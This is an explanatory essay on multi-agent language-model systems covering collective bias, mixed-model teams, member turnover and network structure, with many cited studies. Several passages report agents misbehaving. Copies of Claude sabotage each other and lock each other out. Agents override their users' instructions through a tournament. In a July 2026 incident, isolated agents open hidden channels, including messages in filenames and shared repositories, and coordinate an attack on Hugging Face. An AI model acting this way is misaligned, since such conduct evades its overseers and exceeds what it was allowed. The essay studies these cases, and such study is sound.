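Copies of a model can behave very differently in a group than alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The population nearly always settles on one word, even though no reward depends on the whole population agreeing.

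The researchers used 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. To reduce the computation needed to simulate thousands of agents, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent's memory, then drew choices from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from running the models directly.

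They compared an agent's choice when its memory was empty with the word on which the population settled, and found three kinds of mismatch:

- **Magnified bias.** Agents start with a mild preference, and the population settles on the preferred word more often than that preference would suggest.
- **Created bias.** Agents start out neutral, but the population favours one word.
- **Overturned bias.** The population settles on the word that its members initially liked less. A Llama agent on its own prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay".

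An agent can start with no preference between two words and still react unevenly to mismatches. Suppose it picks each word half the time at first, but after a mismatch switches to "African" more readily than to "White". Each mismatch then shifts the population slightly towards "African". In a small group, a few chance matches on "White" can lead everyone to settle on it before those shifts add up, but in a large group chance averages out and the population settles on "African".

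For GPT-4o populations choosing between those two words, the chance of settling on "African" rose with size:

| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The growth is not linear, and the population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but chance still affected the outcome in populations of around 10,000 when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White". A few large Llama populations never settled on a word.

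Similar reasoning and interaction therefore work together to unify a population of copies. Similar reasoning alone would leave neutral agents choosing at random, so they need interaction to reach a common word. But the model determines how the agents react to one another, and so which word they adopt. Once they all use that word, the population has redundancy rather than synergy.

Flint and colleagues tested only populations of one model, in which any agent could meet any other, and they note that mixed populations remain to be studied. Their results suggest that mixing could matter a lot. When the options were "her" and "his", individual agents on all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his". These results don't show what a population of half Qwen and half Llama agents would do.

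### Copies with incompatible tasks

Copies of a model can have different goals even if they reason alike, because their instructions can differ. Anthropic tested such a case with three instances of one Claude model. Each had four hours to rewrite the same Python software in another programming language, and the target language was different for each instance. The instances started with no information about one another.

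With every model tested, the instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, sometimes by locking the others out of the system or disguising their own programs. Identical weights were not enough to give the copies a common goal, because their goals came mainly from their instructions, which conflicted.

The three copies did reason alike, and this may have made the conflict worse. Each was carrying out a legitimate instruction but at first failed to consider that the others might be doing the same, so all three ended up fighting each other. Sharing every weight did not prevent this, even though sharing genes gives biological relatives a reason to cooperate.

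Which model the copies ran on strongly affected how the conflict ended. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force, with one instance locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. In some runs with the Mythos models, one instance won by force and later undid what it had done, so a truce didn't always mean the agents had behaved well throughout.

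In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to hold a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The instance working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing instances accepted the result and gave up their original tasks.

Jørgensen and colleagues' test for collective agency helps to describe the change. During the fight, a model with one decision-maker would predict the copies' behavior badly, because a single agent wouldn't keep undoing its own work. After the tournament, treating the three as one agent that wants a fast program in the winning language might predict their behavior quite well. The tournament also resembles the procedures that List and Pettit expect a group agent to have, since it turned three incompatible positions into one that the group could act on. The copies became more like one agent because they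 reached an agreement, which overrode two users' instructions.

Anthropic did not run the experiment with a mix of models among the three agents, so the results don't show whether copies make peace more easily than different models would. A Mythos 5 instance might find it easier to propose a truce to an agent that thinks as it does, or it might do just as well with any reasonable partner.

### Does mixing models help?

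Two models can differ in skill, meaning one is right more often, or in outlook, meaning they are right about different things even if they are equally accurate. Comparisons of mixed and single-model teams often don't separate the two.

Suppose one reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time and two others are each wrong 40 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 20.8 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the best reviewer alone, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the stronger one.

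Chen's experiments used 15 models, which can form 455 different teams of three. On average, a team's majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

Chen then compared models of similar accuracy on the hard set. Three answers from different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average, with the advantage ranging from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Using different models therefore seems to help modestly, and a gap in accuracy between them can easily cancel the benefit.

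*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The experiments used three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results below are averages over seven benchmarks for teams that voted. Sixteen identical agents were right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for four agents on a mix of models and 67.7 per cent for two agents that differed in both model and persona. Personas alone helped much less. A team with different personas but the same model needed eight agents to match the sixteen identical ones.

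However, the figure for identical agents is an average over teams running on each of the three models, so a mixed team can beat it without beating sixteen copies of the best of the three. Chen's comparison with the best model is more useful to a builder who can choose any model for every member.

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes the same conflict in earlier work. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that combining answers from different model families gave better responses than any single model, but Li and colleagues found in 2025 that combining several answers from one strong model worked better than mixing families. *When Agents Disagree* points to the final step, in which the system either has a judge pick one answer or merges them all. The choice between these two methods had the largest effect in its data. The quality of the judge should matter little if all the answers come from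 one model, because those answers differ less.

A team of different models can include one that answers correctly but have no reliable way to pick it. On Chen's easier questions, the best single model of 15 was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 96.7 per cent of the time. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing which model to ask. The most successful achieved about 9 per cent of the possible gain, and that could have been luck. One of the four methods used a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the same top model for every question.

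Builders can test models before choosing a team. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that does this and picks a team for both the skill of its members and the differences between their mistakes. Its teams did better than teams picked for skill alone. Builders can also use different models for different jobs. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team of three had one agent search for information, one answer and one verify. Using a smaller model for the search and answer agents cut costs by 41.8 per cent and hardly affected performance, as long as the verifier kept the larger model.

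Discussion removes some of the differences between agents that a mixed team starts with. Reading common records can do the same. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how much the members of 30-agent debating teams agreed, and converted this into an effective team size. On three benchmarks, single-model teams had an effective size of 1.1 to 1.8, and mixed teams 1.3 to 2.3.

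### When mixed teams coordinate worse

Mixing models can be more harmful when agents have to act together than when they vote, which only requires them to answer the same question. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested teams of three agents in a survival game where they explore, mine, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to finish, within a short time, what another started.

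The researchers scored six mixed teams and compared each with the average of three single-model teams, one for each of its models. All six did worse on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, which is a large drop because the scores were already low. Five of the six did better on the game's other tasks, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

Skill explains the gain fairly well. A team gets credit for an achievement if any one member manages it, so one strong player can raise the score of two weak ones. Skill could also explain part of the loss, because a weak player can spoil a joint action.

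But it probably doesn't explain all of it. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0 per cent on coordination, while the three single-model teams averaged 11.9 per cent. Even the lowest-scoring single-model team reached 8.8 per cent. Reassigning the models' roles raised the mixed team's score to 8.6 per cent, so part of the problem was a poor division of labour.

Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have different communication habits and plan over different lengths of time. Communication matters in this game, since a team of Gemini agents fell from 17.5 to 5.3 per cent on coordination when it could not send messages. If one agent writes "ready" to mean that it will act now and another takes it to mean that it will act next turn, they fail to coordinate even if both are competent. Copies of one model are more likely to agree on such meanings without discussing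 them. The researchers call their results on mixed teams initial evidence, because they come from one game and most teams played it only ten times.

### What binds a mixed group

Using the same model for every member helps a group act as one agent mainly because the members share habits, which keep conflict low as long as their instructions are compatible. A group of different models needs something else to keep conflict low, such as a written specification, an agreed meaning for each message or a rule for settling disagreements. The case for calling a mixed group with such a mechanism a group agent may be stronger than the case for a group of copies. When different models keep working towards one goal, shared training is a less likely explanation, so the goal is more likely to come from how the group is organized.

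Using different models gives a group more potential for synergy, but the group benefits only if it can integrate the models' knowledge. Chen's 15 models had no good way to do this.

In the selection sense, copies of a model persist or disappear with that model, but a team of different models persists or disappears together only if its owner treats it as a unit.

The software team's builder could reasonably run both coders on the same model, because they need to fit their work together quickly, and run the reviewer on a different one. The reviewer's model should be at least as accurate as the one it replaces, and the reviewer should have the authority to block a change. If it has only one vote, two coders that share a blind spot will outvote it on the bugs it was there to catch.

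## Replacing members over time

A firm can remain the same firm after all its original employees have left, and a body survives the death of most of its cells. In both cases, newcomers take over the roles, records or habits of those they replace. A group of AI agents can last in the same way. If the software team's builder replaces the reviewer, the new agent takes over the job of reviewing and a list of known bugs, and joins two coders who expect someone to check their work.

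Turnover mainly bears on agency, because it helps to show whether a goal or belief belongs to the group or only to certain members.

A builder can interrupt a group's membership in three ways:

- Replacing a member puts a different agent into its role, perhaps one that runs on another model.
- Resetting a member erases its private memory but keeps its model, name and instructions.
- Ending the group stops every member and removes the roles and records that others could take over.

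Replacing an agent is much the same as resetting it if the new agent has the same model and instructions. Stopping all the members doesn't necessarily end the group. The builder could shut down the whole software team on Friday and start four new agents on Monday with the same roles and notes, and the customer might not notice.

### A small model of turnover

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a large group has a convention, such as never merging code without a test, and a share x of its members follow it. Members leave at rate m per week, and their replacements arrive without knowing the convention. Those who don't follow it learn it from those who do, at rate b:

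dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − mx

The first term is the gain from learning, which requires both members who can teach the convention and members who haven't learned it. The second is the loss of followers who leave. The two balance when x = 1 − m/b, if m is smaller than b.

With b = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the average member stays for ten weeks, and the share of members who follow the convention settles at two thirds. With m = 0.4, the average stay falls to two and a half weeks. Followers then leave faster than they can teach newcomers, and the convention dies out.

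Now suppose that newcomers can also learn the convention from a shared store, at rate a. This adds a term that doesn't depend on how many followers are left:

dx/dt = bx(1 − x) + a(1 − x) − mx

| Replacement rate (m) | Learning from members (b) | Learning from the store (a) | Share that follows the convention in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | none | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | none | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
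| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The store also lets the convention recover after losing its last follower, which can't happen without a store, even if turnover then slows down. With a store, the builder could replace every member on the same day and the share would climb back to its old level. But the last row shows that a store has much less effect if newcomers rarely use it.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that members mix evenly and copy the convention without mistakes.

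### What human teams lose

When someone leaves a team, the others may lose track of who knows what. Psychologists call this shared knowledge of who knows what transactive memory. In a 1996 experiment, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan taught people to assemble a radio. Groups that had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone. The advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed people from different training groups, even though they had all learned in a group.

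Agents can keep this knowledge in writing. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a memory system that stores a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of how the team works together. A new coder could use it to find out which colleague understands the payment module. The memory needs updating whenever the membership changes, because an outdated profile would direct the coder to an agent that has left.

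Newcomers can also learn from people they never meet. Tessler and colleagues (2021) had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and then left a message for the next player. The chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

### Handovers between agents

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a similar experiment with language models, and the chains did worse. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, scoring up to five marks per life. In one game, nothing on the screen explained that pressing a button started a timed operation, or that everything would stop three moves later unless the agent had completed it correctly.

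Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. An agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor. All six models learned less in the chain. With four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life, and with the other two, it did only as well as the single agent did in its second or third.

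To find the cause, Liu varied what the next agent received and what the writer of the note could read. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chains lost the most:

| Arrangement | Average marks in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| New agent each life, with a note based on the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| New agent each life, with a note based on the full record | 3.47 |
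| New agent each life, with the full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent throughout | 4.24 |

Bringing in a new agent caused no loss if it could read the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Some rules made sense only to an agent that could compare several lives, and the clues to those rules were lost from the chain of notes before any agent could combine them.

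Passing on notes preserved conclusions better than it produced new ones. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did 89 per cent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. Wrong statements reappeared 60 per cent of the time.

These ten games exaggerate the usual loss because Liu picked the worst ones. Across all 56 games, the ordinary chain averaged 3.77 marks, the chain with notes based on the full record 4.16, and the single agent 4.41. The results also don't show that people are better at handovers. Liu changed the game's layout after every life, so agents could not simply pass on a route, and many games took more than one life to work out.

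Each of Liu's chains used one model throughout, so the experiment was more like resetting a member than replacing it with a different model. *TeamTR* (2026) trained three Qwen models of different sizes as a team, then replaced the smallest with a newer, larger model. The team's score on a mathematics test immediately dropped by 18 per cent, then gradually recovered. Adjusting the newcomer beforehand, using 500 sample situations, largely prevented the drop. Members that train together seem to adapt to one another, so even a more capable newcomer can disrupt the team.

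### Rules that bind newcomers

A group can also attach its habits to roles. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of eight software agents could turn recurring problems into rules. In one run, changes to shared interfaces repeatedly caused trouble, so the agents adopted a rule that a reviewer must check each such change against the written specification and current test results. The software enforced the rule for any agent that held the role. The team proposed it at step 12 of 336, adopted it at step 21, amended it twice and still used it at the end of the run.

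The researchers then gave rules from earlier teams to new agents working on a different project. The new agents had no access to the old teams' code or private memories.

| What the new agents inherited | Test cases passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules to read | 34.6% |
| The same rules, also enforced by software | 41.2% |

Enforcement gave an advantage of 6.5 percentage points over reading alone, but the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

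The experiment shows that a way of working can survive the loss of every member. It doesn't show that the group survived, because the new agents also had a different product to build. They were perhaps more like a second group that had adopted the first one's methods.

### Generations of agents

Researchers have also replaced part of a population at a time, so that newcomers can learn from those who remain. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to cooperate. After each game, the better-scoring half stayed, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those on GPT-4o, while groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. Strategies were handed down the same way each time, so how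 cooperative the population became depended heavily on the model. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Inheritance can also make members more alike. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent received a slightly altered copy of an existing agent's instructions. In the market condition that drove agents to use fewer tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs, compared with none of 10 in a neutral condition.

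Newcomers can change a group as well as learn from it. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that a committed minority can make a population of language-model agents switch conventions. If a builder replaced several members at once with agents that had the same fixed habit, the remaining members might adopt it.

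Some groups keep their character without their members learning much, because they attract agents that already fit. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 communities over 100 days on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The communities' vocabularies grew further apart, but agents that stayed long did not become more like their neighbours. Newcomers tended to resemble their community from their first post, and the agents that resembled it most stayed active longest.

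Part of this resemblance may be trivial. The researchers compared a newcomer's first post with its own community and with another chosen at random, and an agent that joins a forum about digital currency will post about digital currency. Still, the finding suggests that newcomers may already follow a convention when they arrive, which the turnover model leaves out. If half of them do, the share settles at two thirds even with m = 0.4 and no store. A builder who always adds copies of the same model may get this effect without extra effort. The convention then persists because new members bring it with them, and the group passes on very little.

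### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents running on different companies' models share a group chat and work towards goals such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, which runs it, started with four agents in April 2025 and replaced three of them during the first fundraiser. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. The fundraiser continued and raised $1,984.

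The agents' records reflected these changes. o1's last memory before it left begins by describing "a team of AI agents" and lists GPT-4.1 as a teammate, even though the two overlapped for only about a day. It also includes the team's $7,000 target and the $400 raised by then. Some of the division of labour survived too. Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap* that o1 had been the group's Reddit specialist until Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Its successor also specialised, but chose to make images.

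The fundraiser's survival has simpler explanations than the group persisting as its members changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout and did much of the work, including setting up the donation page and the Twitter account. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the organisers also put the current goal in every agent's instructions, so a newcomer would have had the same goal even if it had never read a message from the others.

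Replacing an agent in the AI Village has usually also meant changing its model, which makes the effects of turnover hard to isolate. For example, AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that o3 regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 did not. If a group improves after such a change, the reason may be that the new model is better at the job.

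Since those early weeks, the Village has mostly grown. Kozobarich counts 27 agents in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Agents now rarely leave, and when they do, it is usually because a company has shut down their model. They write onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned for their successors, but they don't direct new agents to the guides, and they later rediscover the same lessons. This resembles the last row of the turnover table, where newcomers rarely use the store.

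Kozobarich compares the Village with *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans but the texts they write remain after they die. Some of those texts gave rise to lineages of later versions. The texts made knowledge more stable when other agents read and reworked them, but had little effect when successors didn't use them.

Better search alone might not solve the problem. Village agents can ask a question about any period in the group's history, and another AI reads the transcript and answers. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes GPT-5.4's repeated use of this tool as a new kind of busywork.

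Habits may spread more easily than written lessons. Kimi K2.6 joined a second fundraiser in its last days, in 2026, and soon began to flood message boards for agents and then wait around, as others in the group were doing. Tekofsky says only that it "possibly" picked up these habits from them, and an agent with the same instructions might have done the same alone. The second fundraiser raised $510, which is weak evidence that the group had forgotten how to raise money, because the organisers had by then closed the chat to human visitors, the main source of donations the year before.

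### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A much larger group that nobody had designed formed in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents that the company meant to keep isolated found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

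The agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and used these names to make requests and reply to one another. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

One role passed from an agent to its successor. The agent that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and far more of its budget left, took a similar name and asked for the first agent's notes. The founder sent a file of its findings so that the newcomer could take over its research. Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as a designated successor. It sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The founder kept running for some time after the handover.

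Messages also survived when the agents that wrote them were interrupted. The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and some agents seem to have started saving copies of their notes among the messages so they could recover them.

Only some conventions caught on. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently and told its peers how to use the mailbox. Within half a day, other agents were copying the pattern. Signing messages lasted longer. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the old messages and began signing their own. This is the best evidence from the incident that a convention passed to new members through a record, though the investigation did not cover that later period.

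The agents also had rules about who could change shared work. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not respond. After recalling how another agent had handled an earlier absence, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the absent agent returned, it thanked its teammate for taking over.

At other times, coordination failed. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another told everyone to leave its work alone, then found that someone had changed it anyway. The group was also vulnerable to the loss of its organisers. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that investigators had identified in an attack on Hugging Face. Activity on the attack then fell sharply, though the agents had also found little of use.

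The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the group was coordinated.

### One agent, or many with a common interest?

The case for treating the group as one agent rests on its division of labour, the way later members took over from earlier ones, and the willingness of some members to make sacrifices for the rest. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own task would have had no reason to do this. However, several of them believed they had little chance left anyway, and an agent can be inclined to help its peers without being part of a larger agent.

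Most of the evidence fits many separate agents with a common interest. The agents had similar tasks, many of which were impossible, and about 95 per cent of them ran on the same model. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time found that 97 were interested in how their tasks were scored, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. On List's account, cooperating for a shared benefit doesn't by itself make people a group agent, and the same reasoning applies to these agents.

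The group's ability to re-form is also poor evidence for a lasting group agent. OpenAI erased an earlier collection of messages on 6 July, yet agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Since those records were gone, the most likely explanation is that similar agents in a similar situation made the same discovery again.

The agents in the incident are therefore best described as a large population with a common interest, in which some smaller teams each acted like one agent for a few hours at a time. The team that restored its missing file is a good candidate for such a team, since it had a rule for making decisions and kept to its plan when a member was absent.

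The decline of the attack cannot settle the question, because a single agent would also give up on a project that was producing nothing useful. It would be more revealing if the coordinators of a successful project suddenly stopped working on it. If other agents took over their roles and continued the same plan, it would be much harder to explain the project by the goals of the agents that started it.

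## Who can communicate with whom

A new reviewer on the software team can learn from its colleagues only through the channels open to it. The builder might let all four members write to one another, route every message through the planner, or forbid messages. Channels matter most for integration, because members cannot combine what they know without some way to share it. They also affect agency, because they influence whether any member can give the whole group a goal.

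| Structure | Who has a link | Links among ten members | Most steps between two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nobody | 0 | No route |
| Chain | Each member with the next | 9 | 9 |
| Hub | Everyone with one coordinator | 9 | 2 |
| Full mesh | Everyone with everyone | 45 | 1 |

A mesh of n members has n(n − 1)/2 links, so growing from ten members to twenty raises the number of links from 45 to 190. In a hub or a chain, the same growth raises it from 9 to 19. Losing the coordinator cuts every link in a hub, while the remaining members of a mesh can still communicate after losing any one member.

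A builder can also keep a link open but limit the length, timing or content of messages. The builder might cap each message at 300 characters, as in Liu's handovers, or require members to submit their answers before reading anyone else's. The builder might also let the coders send the reviewer code and test results, but no arguments for accepting them.

### Unity with and without a leader

A hub agent, such as a planner, can unify a group by giving it one decision-maker. If the planner assigns every task and settles every dispute, the team's actions follow from one set of beliefs and goals, and an observer can predict them by treating the team as a single agent. But that single agent may just be the planner, with the other agents as its tools. If the team pursues a different goal after the planner is replaced by one with different priorities, the original goal was the planner's.

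A mesh can unify a group without a leader, because the agents adjust to one another. Suppose ten agents disagree about how many days a feature will take, and each keeps moving its estimate towards the ones it hears. They end up sharing one estimate, though no agent chose it for the group.

In the standard theory, how fast disagreement shrinks depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, a number λ computed from the pattern of links. The slowest-shrinking part of the disagreement falls in proportion to e^(−λt), so it halves every 0.69/λ units of time. With ten members and equally strong links, λ is 10 for a mesh, 1 for a hub and about 0.098 for a chain. The chain takes about ten times as long as the hub and a hundred times as long as the mesh, which is faster partly because it has five times as many links.

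Language models seem to reach agreement about as fast as this theory predicts. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the time agents took to halve their disagreement closely matched the prediction. But the agents did not settle where the theory says they should, at the weighted average of their starting opinions.

### Where a group ends up

A group's consensus may depend much more on the model its agents run on than on how they are connected. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave eight small open models a claim, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a confidence level that the model had supposedly already stated. The model then saw a peer's confidence level and gave a new one of its own. An agent that averaged the two levels would always land between them, but 5 to 24 per cent of answers, depending on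 the model, moved away from the peer's. Some of these moves may have been unrelated to the peer, since the models also changed their stated confidence when no peer had spoken.

Dhayalkar then ran groups of twelve agents on four kinds of network. Changing the network altered a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by up to 82. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B finished at 14 per cent confidence in false claims, and groups on a Qwen model of similar size at 73 per cent. Wording also mattered in simulations of 10,000 agents based on a smaller Qwen model. With the same networks and starting beliefs, average confidence finished at 30 per cent when agents wrote assertively and at 61 per cent when they hedged.

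These findings are compatible with the theory's success in predicting how quickly agents agree, because links affect that speed, while the model and the wording largely determine what the agents agree on. Dhayalkar's title is broader than the evidence, which covers only final beliefs in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

Network structure can matter more when agents gain by making the same choice and it doesn't matter which one they make. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, any simulated agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed these agents on networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*.

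With three of the four models, agents in sparser networks took longer to agree on a word. Populations of 10,000 Qwen agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in a full mesh when each agent had four neighbours, but never more than 1.8 times as long when each had 16. The network with 16 neighbours per agent has 80,000 links, compared with almost 50 million in a full mesh, so a group can get most of a mesh's speed from a tiny share of its links.

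In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won on every network. In one exception, 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" in a full mesh, but settled on "he" in 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four neighbours. In the other, large populations of Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never settled in a full mesh but always settled when each agent had four neighbours. The Llama populations never settled if the researchers reshuffled the links before every meeting.

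An outsider can also redirect the group by controlling a few well-connected members. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word, and found the smallest share of them that converted the population at least half the time. On the most uneven network, the median share was about 3 per cent when these agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they held the least connected ones.

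In Dhayalkar's study, making up to a tenth of the agents stubborn moved the average belief by at most 15 percentage points, but often prevented agreement. This effect may differ from the one in the naming game because agents there lose points whenever they fail to match, while Dhayalkar's agents lost nothing by disagreeing.

### Agreement in parts of a group

Members can agree with everyone they talk to while the group stays divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash play a naming game with ten letters. Every agent had exactly three neighbours, so the eight networks they tested differed only in how the connections were arranged. Four had short routes between all members, while the other four, which the researchers call centralised, had longer routes and often tight clusters.

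By the end, pairs in the centralised networks matched 89 to 94 per cent of the time, yet these groups kept more letters in use than the others because each cluster had settled on its own letter. Agents that bridged clusters matched less often, because they kept hearing different letters from different clusters. An investigator who sampled only conversations between neighbours could easily conclude that the whole group had agreed on one letter.

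How much each agent remembered changed the effect of the network:

| Interactions each agent remembered | Rounds to settle, short routes | Rounds to settle, centralised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

A group "settled" when the number of letters in use stopped falling, even if several remained. Longer memory made the centralised groups settle sooner, but it left groups on both kinds of network more divided, with more letters still in use.

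Builders do not always want agents to agree. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write proposals, then estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. Denser communication made groups converge too early. Increasing group size from three agents to seven raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

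Groups of junior researchers working as equals had the highest effective number of ideas per topic, 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher on quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

Having a leader made a group's proposals less diverse, but proposals from groups of equals with no assigned roles were about as similar as those from groups with a senior leader. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, because senior personas produced more diverse ideas than junior ones when everyone was on an equal footing.

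### Channels that nobody planned

Agents may still be in contact after a builder closes every message channel. If one coding agent renames a function in the shared repository, the other has to use the new name. Ants coordinate similarly, by leaving scent trails that other ants follow. Shared feedback can also carry information. In Riedl's number game, each guess changed the total, which affected whether everyone saw "too high" or "too low" next.

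Agents can use ordinary tools to communicate in ways that a map of permitted messages would not show. In the July 2026 incident, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated left messages in filenames. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

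Copies of one model are prone to the same mistakes even when they cannot communicate, directly or indirectly. Giving two coding agents separate copies of the repository would stop one from influencing the other, but it would not make them any less alike.

As with a shared store, a developer can tell whether one member influences another or merely resembles it by changing what the first writes and checking whether the second then behaves differently. Proposition 16 requires each member's policy to stay fixed whatever happens to the others, so a developer who wants to apply it would need to run such tests on every route between members, not just on messages.

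### How well the different structures perform

The largest controlled comparison of structures is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- Independent members, which had no contact. A final step joined their outputs together without comparing them.
- A centralised group, in which a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results.
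- A decentralised group, in which every member debated with every other.
- A hybrid, with a coordinator and some links between the other members.

They tested 260 combinations of structure, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. A longer version of the work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives these results for five of the six sets of tasks:

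| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The last three columns give the change relative to the single agent. On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, the centralised group did 19.2 per cent worse than the single agent, and the independent group did 1.7 per cent better.

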